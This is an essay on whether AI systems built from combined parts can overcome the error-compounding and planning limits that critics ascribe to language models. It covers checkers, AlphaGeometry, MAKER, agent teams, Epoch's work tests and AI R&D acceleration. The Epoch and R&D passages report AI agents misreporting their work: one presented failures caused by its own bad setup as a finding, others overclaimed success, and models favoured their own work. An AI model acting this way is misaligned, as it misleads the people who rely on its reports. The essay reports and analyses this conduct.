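LeCun's best-known mathematical argument is about autoregressive models, which produce each token from the ones before it. In a series of posts, he supposed that every new token has some chance, e, of leaving the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then (1 − e)ⁿ, or about 0.6% if e is 5% and n is 100. Training can reduce e but not eliminate it, and halving e only about doubles the answer length possible at the same success rate. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that in September 2025 he was still telling an audience at New York University that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed".

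The algebra is correct, but the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that if an error model that allows recovery fits the data better, LeCun's formula is the wrong description of the systems people run. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun said in a 2024 interview that independence was a strong assumption. The assumption that the model can't recover can fail even without an added component. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* notes that a model can write a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer.

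A separate checker changes the arithmetic more dramatically. Suppose the work consists of n steps, such as lines of a proof, and a checker examines each one before the system moves on. It catches a share d of the wrong steps and makes the model try again, but never rejects a correct one. Each attempt can then go three ways:

- It is correct, with probability 1 − e, and the checker accepts it.
- It is wrong and the checker misses it, with probability e(1 − d).
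- It is wrong and the checker catches it, with probability ed, so the model tries again.

The checker accepts an attempt in the first two cases, which have a combined probability of 1 − ed. The chance that an accepted step is wrong is therefore e(1 − d)/(1 − ed). With e at 5% and 100 steps:

| Share of errors caught | Error left per accepted step | Chance that all 100 steps are correct |
|---|---|---|
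| 0% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 7.4% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 35% |
| 95% | 0.26% | 77% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 95% |

A poor checker barely helps, but one that catches 95% of errors turns a system that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. The model itself is no better, and the system needs only about 105 attempts to complete 100 steps. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) traces LeCun's problem to the way an autoregressive model commits to one token at a time. With a checker, the model still writes one token at a time, but the system commits to a step only after that step passes the check.

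Unless the checker is perfect, LeCun is still right that the chance of success falls exponentially with length, though it falls more slowly. Over 1,000 steps, the checker that catches 95% of errors leaves about a 7% chance of getting everything right.

The assumptions are also optimistic about the checker. If it wrongly rejected half of all correct steps, the chance of success over 100 steps would fall from 77% to about 59%, and the system would need twice as many attempts. Retries may not be independent either. A model that misunderstands a step may get it wrong every time, and a checker that misses one error in 20 at random will eventually let one through. If the checker is a copy of the same model, d may be very low. Some steps, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so they have to be checked before they are carried out. Finding the value of d for a real task requires experiments.

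### Limits that do carry over

Even if every part of a system has a limit, the whole may not, because connecting the parts can remove it. The two-layer network computes exclusive-or even though none of its units can do so alone.

Some limits on a part do hold for the whole. Rumelhart and colleagues note that hidden units give no advantage if they only multiply and add, with no threshold or other nonlinear step. If one unit doubles its input and the next triples the result, together they multiply by six, which a single unit could do. For the same reason, a thousand layers of such units still can't compute exclusive-or.

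Missing information is a more practical example. If a patient's file gives no clue to her blood type, ten doctors who see only the file can't work it out, however well they cooperate. LeCun's claim that text leaves out much of how the physical world behaves is an argument of this kind. If he is right, no number of models trained only on text could supply that knowledge. But the limit no longer holds once someone adds a part that can collect the missing information. The doctors could order a blood test, and the models might get what they lack from a camera, a robot or a person in a laboratory.

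Limits set by physical resources also hold for the whole system. If a problem takes 2ⁿ operations and no shortcut exists, a thousand machines working together can handle an n only about 10 larger than one machine can in the same time. Minsky and Papert found patterns for which a perceptron would need more detectors than anyone could physically build. Merrill and Sabharwal make a milder point about their own result, that running a large transformer for as many steps as some problems in P require is probably impractical.

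But many limits of this kind apply to people too. Nobody can deduce a blood type from a file that contains no information about it, or carry out 2¹⁰⁰ operations by hand. AGI only has to match what people can do, so a limit that people share doesn't rule it out. A proof that combined systems cannot reach AGI would have to identify something people can do that no available combination of parts can. None of the results about threshold units, transformers or compounding errors does that.

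## What experiments show when parts are combined

Only experiments can show what a particular combination does. The most useful are ablations, in which researchers remove or swap one component and measure the difference. They are rarer than one might expect, and many of the clearest come from games, geometry and puzzles, where a program can score the result.

### Search, geometry and planning

AlphaGo Zero, the program that learned Go by playing itself, pairs a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The search plays out possible continuations, mostly of moves the network rates highly. In DeepMind's 2017 tests, the network had an Elo rating of about 3,055 when it played its top suggestion without search, and about 5,185 with search.

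A player rated D points below an opponent should win about 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) of their games. For a gap of 2,130 points, that is roughly one win in 200,000. Nobody played that many games, so the figure only illustrates the gap. The network alone was about as strong as the first version of AlphaGo, which beat the European champion in 2015.

The comparison also understates how much search mattered. During training, search found better moves than the network's first suggestions, and the network learned to imitate those moves over millions of games. When a component is removed after training, the other components keep what they learned from it.

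AlphaGeometry combines its two parts differently. Its rule-based prover can deduce what follows from the points and lines in a diagram, but many proofs need a point that isn't there yet. To show that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, for instance, it helps to mark the midpoint of the base and join it to the top, which makes two matching triangles. A language model suggests additions like this one. The prover then deduces what it can, and if it gets stuck, the model suggests another. Google DeepMind tested several versions on 30 olympiad problems:

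| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Prover alone | 14 |
| Prover with suggestions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Prover with handwritten rules for adding points | 18 |
| Prover with AlphaGeometry's own language model | 25 |

GPT-4 had far broader knowledge than AlphaGeometry's language model, but adding it to the prover raised the score by only one problem. The smaller model raised it by 11 because DeepMind had trained it on 100 million artificial proofs to do the job the prover couldn't. So we can't infer much about a system just from the fact that it includes a language model.

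Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, proposed a similar division of labor for planning. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he argued that language models cannot plan by themselves but are very good at generating ideas, so an outside program should certify the final plan. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) describes a design in which the model drafts a plan, outside critics list its flaws, and the model tries again with that list in its prompt. If the critics have an accurate description of the task, any plan they accept is correct.

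With up to 15 rounds of checking and retrying, GPT-4 solved 82% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, compared with about 34% at the first attempt. On the disguised version, which uses odd vocabulary, its success rate rose only from about 4% to about 10%. If the attempts had been independent, 15 of them would have solved nearly all the ordinary problems and almost half of the disguised ones. GPT-4 evidently kept failing on the same problems, and a checker can pick out a good plan only if the model eventually writes one.

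Kambhampati's group also tried using GPT-4 as its own checker on a coloring puzzle in which connected points must have different colors. GPT-4 did worse when it checked its own answers than when it gave a single unchecked answer, partly because it rejected correct answers. A reliable outside checker more than doubled its score. The score was about the same whether the checker explained the mistake or simply told GPT-4 to try again, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the extra attempts.

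The claim that language models can't plan was weakened later the same year, when o1-preview solved almost all the ordinary Blocksworld problems without a checker. But the experiments still show how an outside checker helped a weak planner, and where it stopped helping.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Several groups have tried different combinations on the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle behind Marcus's "knockout blow" of 2025. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

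In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers asked reasoning models to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The paper reports that the models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Eight disks take 255 moves, and the first mistake typically came at around move 40. With ten disks, which take about 1,000 moves, it came within the first 100. The models still had plenty of room to write, so the paper attributes the failures to their reasoning and not to the length limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made little difference.

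A steady rate of small mistakes could explain much of this. If a model makes a mistake once in 40 moves and never recovers, it has about a 0.2% chance of completing 255 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes another of Apple's findings that a steady error rate would not explain. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the models wrote less as the puzzle got harder.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked four models for a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. The solution takes 32,767 moves, but the program needs only a few lines. The models did very well, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The comment cites this as evidence of "intact reasoning capabilities", though it calls the tests preliminary and gives no exact scores. The recursive solution is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model that can recite it may not be able to write a program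 for an unfamiliar puzzle. Someone also has to run the program to produce the moves.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* tried to help the models without code, by having them solve the puzzle a few moves at a time and, in another version, by having two models work on it together. They still had trouble at around eight disks, so Apple was partly right about this puzzle. The same paper found that some of Apple's problems on a second puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution. Models could solve the solvable ones with more than 100 pairs of travelers.

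*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) then broke the work into much smaller pieces. Its system, MAKER, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each call to the language model produced just one move, and the prompt contained only the overall strategy and the current positions of the disks. MAKER sampled each move several times, discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and accepted a move once it led every alternative by a set number of votes.

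The voting does a great deal. Suppose the model picks the right move with probability p, and a move must be k votes ahead to win. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same wrong move. The right move then wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). If the model is right 99% of the time:

| Lead needed | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
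| 2 votes | 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Reaching a four-vote lead takes slightly more than four calls per move on average, so the improvement requires far less compute than training a better model.

But the formula assumes that mistakes are independent. If the model misunderstands one kind of position and picks the right move there only 40% of the time, voting makes the right move even less likely to be chosen. If a move needs a four-vote lead to win, the right one would win about 17% of the time, and a single position like that could ruin the whole run.

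MAKER also leaves the hardest part of most real projects to people, who had to know the strategy, write it into the prompt and see that the job could be split into a million almost identical pieces. The paper states that its focus is execution. An ordinary program could make all the moves in a moment, so the result matters mainly as evidence that a system can make a million moves reliably even if the model it uses cannot be trusted to make a few hundred in a row.

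### A mathematician, a model and a proof checker

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge released it as millions of lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library have since verified the proof.

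*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. A simpler "toy" version of the problem had brought together two quite different ideas, and Alpöge set out to combine them in the real one. He found the right setting, and from then on Claude increasingly took over. Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line." For example, the proof needed a chain of certain constructions, and Claude suggested its length, an idea Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

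His timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends on November 16 with the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a broader version. So a rival company was arguably a fourth contributor, because its published work gave the others a starting point.

The combination worked, but no ablation shows how much each part contributed. Nobody has published an attempt by Claude to prove the hypothesis without Alpöge, or by Alpöge with a weaker model. His account is valuable, but people often find it hard to say where an idea came from, especially after weeks of conversation. The experiment is also getting harder to do, because future models will probably train on the proof and a fair test will need a model from before November.

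Lean's contribution is easier to see, at least in checking the finished proof. Reading 250,000 pages at 50 pages a day would take a person almost 14 years. With Lean, other mathematicians could trust the result within days. Lean's error messages may also have helped Claude find the proof, but we can't tell from the finished code.

The same parts can also divide the work differently. In August, Claude found a new result about the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, additional Claude agents reviewed the proofs, searched for counterexamples, downloaded 54 papers to check whether the result was already known, and proved it again from scratch. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the findings. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, did so while Claude and another employee wrote a Lean version. In that account, the mathematicians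 mostly got involved after the discovery, whereas in November Alpöge chose the direction.

### When more agents make things worse

In spring 2023, hobbyists and programmers rushed to connect GPT-4 to tools and let it run by itself. The best-known result, AutoGPT, prompted the model to break a goal into tasks, carry one out by searching the web or running code, store the outcome and choose the next task. It had most of the parts that people said language models lacked, including memory, tools and a plan. It became very popular, but users soon found that it repeated itself, lost track of the goal and ran up bills without finishing much.

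A test called GAIA measured the failure later that year. Its questions require skills such as browsing the web and reading files, and people got 92% of them right. AutoGPT correctly answered about 14% of the easiest questions, compared with 9% for GPT-4 alone. It got almost none of the middle-level questions right, slightly fewer than GPT-4 alone, and neither could answer any of the hardest.

AutoGPT's basic idea of running a language model in a loop was sound, but its model in 2023 made too many mistakes and often couldn't tell when a step had failed. The loop gave the model more chances to go wrong. The mini-SWE-agent scaffold is simpler than AutoGPT's, but it works well with a much better model. A combined system can perform poorly because of one weak part, then work well once somebody replaces that part.

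Adding agents to a working system doesn't always help either. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran one of the most careful experiments on this. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, agents work separately and the system merges their answers.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks the results.
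- In a decentralized team, agents talk directly to one another.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also talk among themselves.

The study covered 260 combinations of team, model and task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so a team couldn't win just by spending more. The results varied enormously:

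| Task | Type of team | Change in score, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Centralized | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Decentralized | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | All four types | −39% to −70% |

These are relative changes. If a single agent scored 30% on each task, a team would score about 54% on financial analysis and, in the worst case, 9% on the planning game. Financial analysis splits up easily because one agent can look at revenue while another looks at costs. In the planning game, each step depends on the ones before it, so the agents had to keep telling each other what had changed. Their short messages left things out, whereas a single agent can see the whole history.

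By the researchers' measure, teams of agents working independently also multiplied errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, because nobody checked each agent's work before it went into the final answer. An orchestrator that checked the work reduced this to 4.4 times.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could already score above about 45% on a task. That threshold is only a rough guide, because their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in scores and many individual cases will not fit it. The experiment also gave teams and single agents the same total budget, which left each agent in a team with less. A company with a valuable problem could instead give every agent a full budget. The experiment therefore tests whether teams use computing power more efficiently, but not what a team could do if its owner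 paid ten times as much.

The model did better at the narrower task of choosing among five arrangements, picking the best one 87% of the time on held-out combinations. This suggests that the type of task helps predict whether a team will do well.

The effort of coordinating can also limit the size of a team. Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. If everyone has to talk to everyone else, n workers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 8 workers form 28 pairs and 16 form 120.

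*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of AI agents on building applications. As teams grew, the number of tokens each agent used fell until there were around eight agents, then rose. Beyond that point, each agent had to do more work even though there were more agents to share it. This doesn't show that eight is the ideal size, because total token use kept rising, and tokens measure cost rather than the quality of the finished software. A customer might pay for 20 agents if they produced a better application.

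### Work without an answer key

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested whether models can do its own staff's work. In the October 2026 version of the test, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and writing short reports (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Each model was therefore part of a combined system with most of the tools a person would use.

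*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to a human employee. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the other models it was testing, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. It had the right tools for the experiment, but none of them could show that its own setup had caused the result.

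By November there were newer models to test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. This preference is a serious problem for any system that relies on a model to check its own work.

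A score of 82% doesn't mean a model can do 82% of the job, since the remaining items may be the hardest. But a model that can't replace an employee can still be useful. Hong and colleagues had already dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough in one try, and Epoch now automates part of that work. The test also doesn't show what the models could do with a person correcting them along the way, as Alpöge presumably did.

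*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a failure on a task that did have a clear score. Owen and Bye asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, but their best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement that the human researchers' method had produced. Automatic scoring was not enough, at least with that budget and those models. The subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", warns against relying on the agents' own reports.

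In other results, performance improved but the cause is unclear. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5% when the test came out to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. But the newer models also had stronger scaffolds. Measuring how much each change contributed would require running the old model with the new scaffold and the new model with the old one. Only the total matters to a customer, but predicting what the next model or scaffold will do requires knowing the separate contributions.

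### When combining helps

Combining components helps most clearly when one supplies what another lacks and either a component or a third party can easily check the answers. AlphaGeometry's language model generates points for the diagram that the prover would never add. The prover then reliably checks whether they lead to a proof, so a bad point only wastes time.

The less often a model is right, the cheaper each check has to be. If a fraction q of attempts succeed and each attempt costs c to make and check, finding a correct answer costs about c/q on average. With a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts, that is about $1 if each attempt costs one cent, but about $100,000 if checking each attempt takes a $1,000 training run. This may be part of why agents do so much better at proofs than at inventing training methods, though their ideas for training methods could also have been worse.

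Combining components helps much less when they share the same weakness. GPT-4 was bad at checking its own graph colorings, two models working together got stuck on the Tower of Hanoi at about the same puzzle size as one, and the models Epoch tested rated their own work too highly. Coordination can also cancel the gains even when every agent is competent, as it did in the planning game.

There are exceptions. MAKER's agents are identical, so none can do anything the others can't. The system works because their mistakes are mostly random, and voting removes random mistakes. The teams in Kim and colleagues' financial tests had no perfect checker, only an orchestrator that was also a language model. They still gained because the work split into parts that needed little discussion.

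Results like these are also easy to explain after the fact, by saying that the parts of a successful combination were complementary and the parts of a failed one shared a weakness. The idea is useful only if someone can apply it before the experiment. The 87% success rate on held-back cases is some evidence that this is possible, but only for choosing among five ways to organize the same models. Nobody has shown that they can reliably predict what an entirely new component will add.

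### The experiments nobody publishes

Researchers are more likely to publish a combination that works than one that doesn't, so a published gain may be due to chance. Suppose 20 teams each add a useless component to a system that gets half of all problems right, and each compares the old and new versions on 100 fresh problems. Chance alone will typically make the two scores differ by about 7 percentage points, and the luckiest team can expect a gain of about 13 points. If only that team publishes, readers will conclude that its component works.

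Demonstrations have a similar problem. The Riemann proof is famous, but there is no list of the other open problems that mathematicians have tried to solve with Claude and a proof checker, or of how long they spent before giving up, so nobody can work out how often this combination succeeds. Companies also have an obvious reason to announce only their successes. Epoch's tests are useful partly because Epoch published them even though the models fell short. Kim and colleagues tested every type of team on a fixed set of tasks, so their results include the 70% loss as well as the 80.8% gain.

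The missing failures make the published record look much too good as evidence that adding components usually helps. But one real success is enough to show that some combination can do a particular thing, however many other attempts failed. The Lean proof is correct even if a thousand other attempts at famous problems failed. Risk assessors often ask whether any combination can do something, because an attacker needs only one that works. Risk assessors still need to know how often it works and what it costs, and a single success is little evidence of either.

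## How soon and how suddenly could a missing part arrive?

Experiments can't test a part that doesn't exist yet. LeCun, Sutton and Chollet each think AGI needs something that nobody has made work at scale, and people who find this reassuring usually assume it will take a long time to arrive. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that something is missing, then tries to estimate how long it will take to arrive.

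He starts by asking how big the missing advance is. He lists as landmarks neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, transformers and language models in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason before answering in 2024. LeCun accepts deep learning but thinks language models were a wrong turn, so on this view LeCun is waiting for an advance about as important as the transformer. A more demanding critic might want one as important as deep learning itself.

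### A forecast from one number

Alexander then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has gone on for some time will probably go on for about as long again. Suppose the last advance of the right size came T years ago. If we know nothing else, we could be at any point in the gap between that advance and the next, so the fraction of the gap that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next advance comes within t years if the whole gap is at most T + t years, which means that fraction is at least T/(T + t). The chance of that is t/(T + t).

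In 2026 the transformer was nine years old and modern deep learning was sixteen:

| Next advance arrives within | As big as the transformer (T = 9) | As big as deep learning (T = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 16% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% |
| 10 years | 53% | 38% |
| 20 years | 69% | 56% |
| 50 years | 85% | 76% |

The chance reaches 25% after three years in one case and a little over five in the other. Alexander points out that this is about as long as people who believe in language models expect AGI to take. The same formula gives a 15% chance that the next transformer is more than 50 years away, but a one-in-four chance of it arriving so soon is enough for his argument, which is only that nobody can safely assume the danger is far off.

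The weak point is T, because there is no agreed way to measure the size of an idea. People can get almost any answer by choosing which past advance to compare the missing one to. If it is only as big as the reasoning models of 2024, the chance reaches 25% in eight months. If it is as big as the step to several layers in 1967, that takes about 20 years. If it is as big as the procedure for training several layers, which dates from the mid-1980s and isn't on Alexander's list, it takes 13 or 14 years.

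It's also hard to recognize an important idea when it first appears. Most people noticed the transformer only when ChatGPT came out five years later. An equally important idea may already have been published (LeCun would presumably name JEPA), in which case the remaining question is how long it will take to make it work.

The sample is also tiny, since the formula uses a single gap. In 1977, ten years after the 1967 entry, the formula would have given even odds of another landmark by 1987, but the next one on the list came in 2010. In 2009, it would have given about a 2% chance of a landmark within a year, and one arrived. Two bad forecasts in opposite directions don't refute a formula that only gives probabilities, but six landmarks are little evidence for it.

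The short-range estimates don't depend much on Lindy's law. If advances instead arrive at random, at a steady average of one every nine years, the chance of one within three years is 28%, compared with 25% under Lindy's law. The two assumptions differ more over 20 years, when the steady rate gives 89% and Lindy's law gives 69%.

A bigger problem is that the next advance may not be the one AGI needs, or may be only the first of several. If AGI needs two more advances of this size, and they arrive at the same steady rate, the chance of having both takes almost nine years to reach 25%, compared with less than three years for one.

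Alexander also replies to the objection that the easy discoveries have already been made. He answers that the number of researchers usually grows fast enough to make up for this, and in AI it has grown unusually fast, so he treats the Lindy figures as an upper bound on the wait. Cheaper computing also lets more people try. By one rough estimate from 2025, a training run that uses as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime would cost about $200,000, falling to around $30,000 within five years.

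The other objection is that a new idea takes years to develop, as the transformer did over five years. Alexander says most of that time was spent scaling up, and companies now have the computers. But he lists the 2022 chatbots as a separate landmark, so some of the time was spent finding another idea. Companies may also lack the right data. The internet provided a huge supply of text for training language models, but nobody has a comparable store of experience for a machine that learns by acting in the world.

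### How many parts, and how many routes

The number of missing parts matters as much as when any one of them arrives. Suppose AGI needs three more parts, and each has a 60% chance of arriving by some date. If news about one part wouldn't change the odds for the others, the chance of having all three by then is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. So a forecaster can think each part is more likely than not to arrive by that date and still think AGI is unlikely by then.

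Suppose instead that AGI could be reached by three independent routes, each with a 20% chance of succeeding by the same date. The chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 49%. A forecaster can therefore be pessimistic about every route and still think AGI is about as likely as not by that date.

Independence does a lot of the work in both sums. All the approaches draw on the same supply of money, computing power and skilled people, so they will tend to do well or badly together. In the extreme case they all succeed or all fail:

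| | Independent | All succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts needed, each 60% likely | 22% | 60% |
| Any one of three routes enough, each 20% likely | 49% | 20% |

The truth is probably between the columns. There may also be several routes that each need several parts. If there are three independent routes, and each needs three independent parts that are each 60% likely, the chance of AGI is 52%.

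People can abuse this arithmetic to make AGI look almost impossible, by splitting one missing ability into ten steps, or almost certain, by listing ten slightly different research programs. LeCun wants a world model, Sutton wants an agent that predicts what its actions will lead to, and Marcus wants symbolic models of the world. The critics don't agree on whether these are three parts, three routes, or three descriptions of one thing, and until that is settled, their doubts can't be added up to estimate a date.

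### The missing gear

A clock with one gear missing doesn't run at all. If AI is like that, it could look harmless until someone supplies the last part, and then improve enormously in a short time. This is often called the "missing gear" argument.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, discussed the sudden arrival of a missing part in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), under the name "secret sauce". He doubted it would happen, mainly because he knew of no really good historical example. When a widely wanted technology depended on a key insight, someone had usually found that insight long before, or found a weak version that others improved over many years. For instance, attention was already improving translation programs about three years before the transformer.

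Christiano expected AI to follow the usual pattern, with mediocre versions of each ability arriving before good ones. He would count a takeoff as gradual if the world economy doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be far faster than any in history. He also noted that gradual progress would bring large effects sooner, because weaker AI would already be changing the world before superhuman AI arrived.

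Byrnes argues the opposite in *Foom & Doom* (2025). ("Foom" is slang for a sudden explosion in an AI's abilities.) He thinks human intelligence comes mostly from one fairly simple learning algorithm in the brain's cortex, because the brain's design fits in a rather small genome and evolution changed little between the apes and us. People with that same brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets. He guesses that once an AI built on such an algorithm does anything impressive, making it superhuman might take 30 person-years of work or less. Thirty person-years is half a year for a team of 60.

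He accepts that valuable inventions rarely remain undiscovered, but offers exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These are weak examples because Christiano had been asking about problems that many people were trying to solve, and nobody had thousands of researchers and billions of dollars working on a better suitcase. The brain is a better argument, but it's also disputed. Existing neural networks may already do much of what the cortex does, and the simplicity of the genome doesn't show that researchers will find the algorithm easily or all at once.

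The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, and that people and machines get better at them by accumulating many tools and pieces of knowledge rather than by finding one secret. Research on innovation generally finds that most of the value comes from numerous small improvements, so he expects AI progress to be spread across many organizations, with no team suddenly far ahead. In a 2018 blog post, he proposed testing this with citation data. If citations were much more concentrated in a few papers in machine learning than in other fields, he would take that as evidence that the field progresses in unusually large jumps.

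Recent history partly supports both Hanson and Byrnes. Leading companies have mostly stayed within months of one another, and DeepSeek soon matched o1, much as Hanson would expect. But Hanson also wrote a 2008 post called "I Heart CYC", and a single general method of learning from text outperformed Cyc's millions of handwritten facts, which looks more like Byrnes's picture. GPT-6's jump on ARC-AGI-3 was sudden, although the same model still fell well short of an employee in Epoch's tests.

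The claim that language models are not enough is consistent with both Hanson's view and Byrnes's. If Hanson is right, a lot of work remains, and people will have time to watch each improvement and respond to it. If Byrnes is right, today's systems give little warning of what is coming, and safety methods designed for language models may not suit whatever replaces them. A delay could make the jump bigger, because more computers will be ready to run the new algorithm when it works. Anyone reassured by the claim is therefore assuming, without support from the claim itself, that many parts are missing and that they will arrive slowly.

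### Models that help to build their successors

Language models could help researchers find the missing part sooner, even if the models never become part of an AGI. The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data.

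According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have improved only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

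The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The study wasn't a controlled experiment, so the 80% is a judgment. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", as METR puts it. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers go faster. Its incentives are unclear, since it was about to sell shares to the public but its chief executive had just called on the industry to slow down, as Altoona Mirror's *Research group* (2026) reports.

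The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, mentions that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The unreleased models made it harder to believe that there had been one jump and no lasting acceleration, as someone could argue from the released models alone.

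Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but took no part in the study and was giving her own opinion. Better models come partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms, and only the second has sped up, so she estimates that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labor, so doubling progress takes four times as much labor and tripling it takes nine times as much. She raises her estimate further because each new improvement is harder to find than the last, and concludes that the researchers have sped up about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

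This depends on her assumption that labor and experiments matter equally. Doubling progress would take only about 2.5 times as much labor if labor counted for three quarters of the total, but 16 times as much if it counted for one quarter.

The other main source is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which ones to delegate. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their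 team for three months' access to the best agents.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs the models.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the OpenAI figures, and similar ones from Google, to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam extrapolates from benchmark scores that the best models of September 2026 should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. The companies' internal data imply that, at the same success rate, the tasks would take a person only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The gap is smaller when the same models are compared, but it's still a factor of 33 for OpenAI.

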